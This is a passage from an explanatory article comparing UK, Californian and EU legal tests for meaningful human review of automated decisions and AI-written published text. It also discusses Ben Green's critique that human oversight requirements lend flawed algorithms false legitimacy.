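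The ICO's criteria are not yet final. The consultation had a closing date of 29 May (ICO, 2026), and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and was collecting evidence about AI agents for it until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Articles 22A to 22D apply in the meantime, so an organisation cannot wait for the final wording before giving its reviewers real authority.

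### California's three requirements

California defines in the regulation itself when a decision counts as human. Its rules on automated decisions, whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. For a decision to count as human, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis, according to the text quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

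A reviewer who sees only the system's output would fail the second requirement. If the register's reviewer read the draft about the charger but never opened the customer's report, the decision would count as automated under California's test, assuming it concerned a person and was significant. Critics said the definition was too broad. California's privacy agency, the CPPA, replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that the duties apply only when a business uses the technology to make a significant decision.

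In all three places, a sufficiently involved person relieves the organisation of duties, and the person affected by the decision loses the matching rights. A German whose bank automates a refusal can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a second case, in February 2025, the EU court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a company claiming a trade secret must put that claim to the authority or court. If a bank clerk genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 and the special right to that explanation no longer apply. An applicant turned down by a careless clerk can therefore be worse off than one turned down by a computer, unless the courts look closely at what the clerk did.

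### Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people remotely by their faces. Developers must enable the overseer to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer or bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

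Depending on the risk, someone who watches a system and can stop it may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act without approving each output. A lender could therefore have good controls under the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody considered the individual loan refusals.

Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they find it disproportionate. In the Detroit case, an examiner and a supervisor both looked at the match, but a supervisor who starts from the examiner's answer has hardly verified it separately.

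The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is easy to meet with a training course or an on-screen notice. The trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt that either is enough, since 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from faulty advice. A developer who took the duty seriously would test whether overseers reject wrong outputs, not just whether they can define automation bias.

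These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said how to comply, how to enforce the rule or who the person in the loop is. The last complaint is a little unfair, since Article 26 describes the person quite well. But the article does not limit the number of cases per day, so a competent, trained reviewer with authority could still have only 34 seconds for each one.

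A company may also lack the information that its overseers need. Many recruitment systems run on a language model from another supplier, and that supplier may reveal little about how the model works. Punzi and colleagues warn that the builder of such a system may struggle to collect the evidence for compliance, and the employer who uses it may then struggle to oversee it. Article 86 gives people, including job applicants, a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even when a person made the final decision.

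### Published text that needs no AI label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act applies directly to a product-safety register's warnings, although the register is not among the Act's high-risk uses. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to label it as AI-generated. They may omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

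The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each part. They list consumer safety as a matter of public interest. A review requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Grammar correction, quick approval without engaging with the content, review by a second AI system and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not count. The Commission published the guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the rule took effect. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

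One of the guidelines' examples of text that qualifies for the exception closely resembles the register's situation. In that example, an official approves AI-generated public safety warnings before a public agency distributes them. A reviewer who spends six minutes on the charger draft and calls the customer has clearly checked the facts. A reviewer who must get through 840 drafts a day probably has not, and the register would have to label those warnings. It would also have to label the recall notices it publishes without review, no matter how rarely they are wrong.

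Editorial responsibility is easier to arrange. The register itself can hold it, as a newspaper's publisher does, so it need not name the reviewer. But under the guidelines, the responsible person, organisation or job title should be easy to find, with contact details, so that a manufacturer who thinks a warning is wrong knows whom to write to.

The exception no longer applies if an AI system changes the substance of the text after a person has signed it off. A register that publishes only the exact text a reviewer approved avoids this problem. The wording is somewhat unclear about small changes, because one sentence covers any AI rewording after sign-off and the next covers only "substantive" intervention. Automatically correcting a typo such as "chager" should be harmless. Translation is a more practical worry. The guidelines accept an AI-supported translation that a person has reviewed,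 so if software translates an approved warning into Polish, presumably someone should check the Polish too or the register should label it.

The rule does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes only for the user who asked for it, because nobody has published it. It probably would not cover Apple's summaries either, even the false ones, because each phone produced them for its owner. AI-written Community Notes on X are public, and people rate them, but the raters need no knowledge of the subject, and it is not obvious who holds editorial responsibility for a note. Anyone who runs an AI note-writer would be unwise to count on the exception.

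Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The firm adds that text from before 2 August also needs a label if the organisation publishes it later and the exception does not apply, so a register with a backlog cannot treat its old drafts as exempt.

The British and Californian tests concern decisions about people, while Article 50(4) concerns published text, but an organisation can compare how each would treat the same habits. This table assumes a trained reviewer with the authority to change the result:

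| What the reviewer does | Meaningful involvement (UK draft) | Human involvement (California) | No AI label needed (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the spelling and approves | No | No | No |
| Checks a random tenth of outputs beforehand | Only for that tenth | Only for that tenth | Only for that tenth |
| Looks only when someone complains | No | Probably not | No |
| Checks the evidence every time but misses 75% of errors | Probably | Probably | Probably |

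In the bottom row, where the catch rate is 25%, more than half of the register's published warnings would be wrong. The register could still publish all of them without a label, because the exception depends on whether someone checked the facts, not on how many errors they found.

### Whether people can do what the laws require

Green (2021) built a broader criticism around this point in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in a journal in 2022. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

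The second, more damaging step of the argument is that requiring human overseers makes an algorithm look safe even if they cannot catch its errors. An agency can then adopt a flawed tool because a person will check it, and when the tool does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Green told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules, according to the Ford School (2025), where Green teaches.

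A rule against solely automated decisions would not have prevented the arrest of Robert Williams, because an examiner, a supervisor, detectives and a magistrate all took part. Similarly, Uber could meet the Dutch authority's main objection by having someone look at each suspension before it takes effect, but drivers would gain very little if that person had only a few seconds and saw only the fraud score.

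Green proposes to shift the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. For the register, staff would plant errors in a trial run, measure how many the reviewer caught, and publish the rate before the system went live. If the reviewer caught only 25%, it would be hard to persuade anyone that review made the warnings reliable.

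There are good answers to parts of this criticism. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. Professional transcriptionists who had a recording to check against removed most of the significant errors from dictated medical notes. The British and Californian criteria at least push organisations towards such conditions, by requiring reviewers to have authority and knowledge and to consider the underlying information. A rule that organisations can follow badly may still be worth having if regulators can punish them for it, and the Uber fine shows that they can in the crudest cases.

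Human review also does more than catch errors. Someone turned down by a bank may want to speak to an employee who can hear their side and change the decision. Article 22 protects that opportunity even if the employee is no more accurate than the computer.

Lawmakers can require both individual and institutional oversight. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. This resembles Green's first stage, but it requires only a description of the oversight, not evidence for it, and gives the public no vote. Green's second stage would be hard to extend to private companies, because people don't expect a public hearing each time a bank changes its credit model. Hearings can become a formality too.

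Green's demand for evidence is the part of the proposal most worth adopting, and it can be adopted without a public hearing. None of the British, Californian or European tests of human involvement sets a minimum catch rate or requires an organisation to measure one. A regulator could add such a requirement to its guidance without a new law. The ICO already wants organisations to record how a person took part in each decision, and they could add the results of tests with planted errors to those records. If reviewers caught 25% of the planted errors, a regulator would find it much harder to accept that the review was meaningful.
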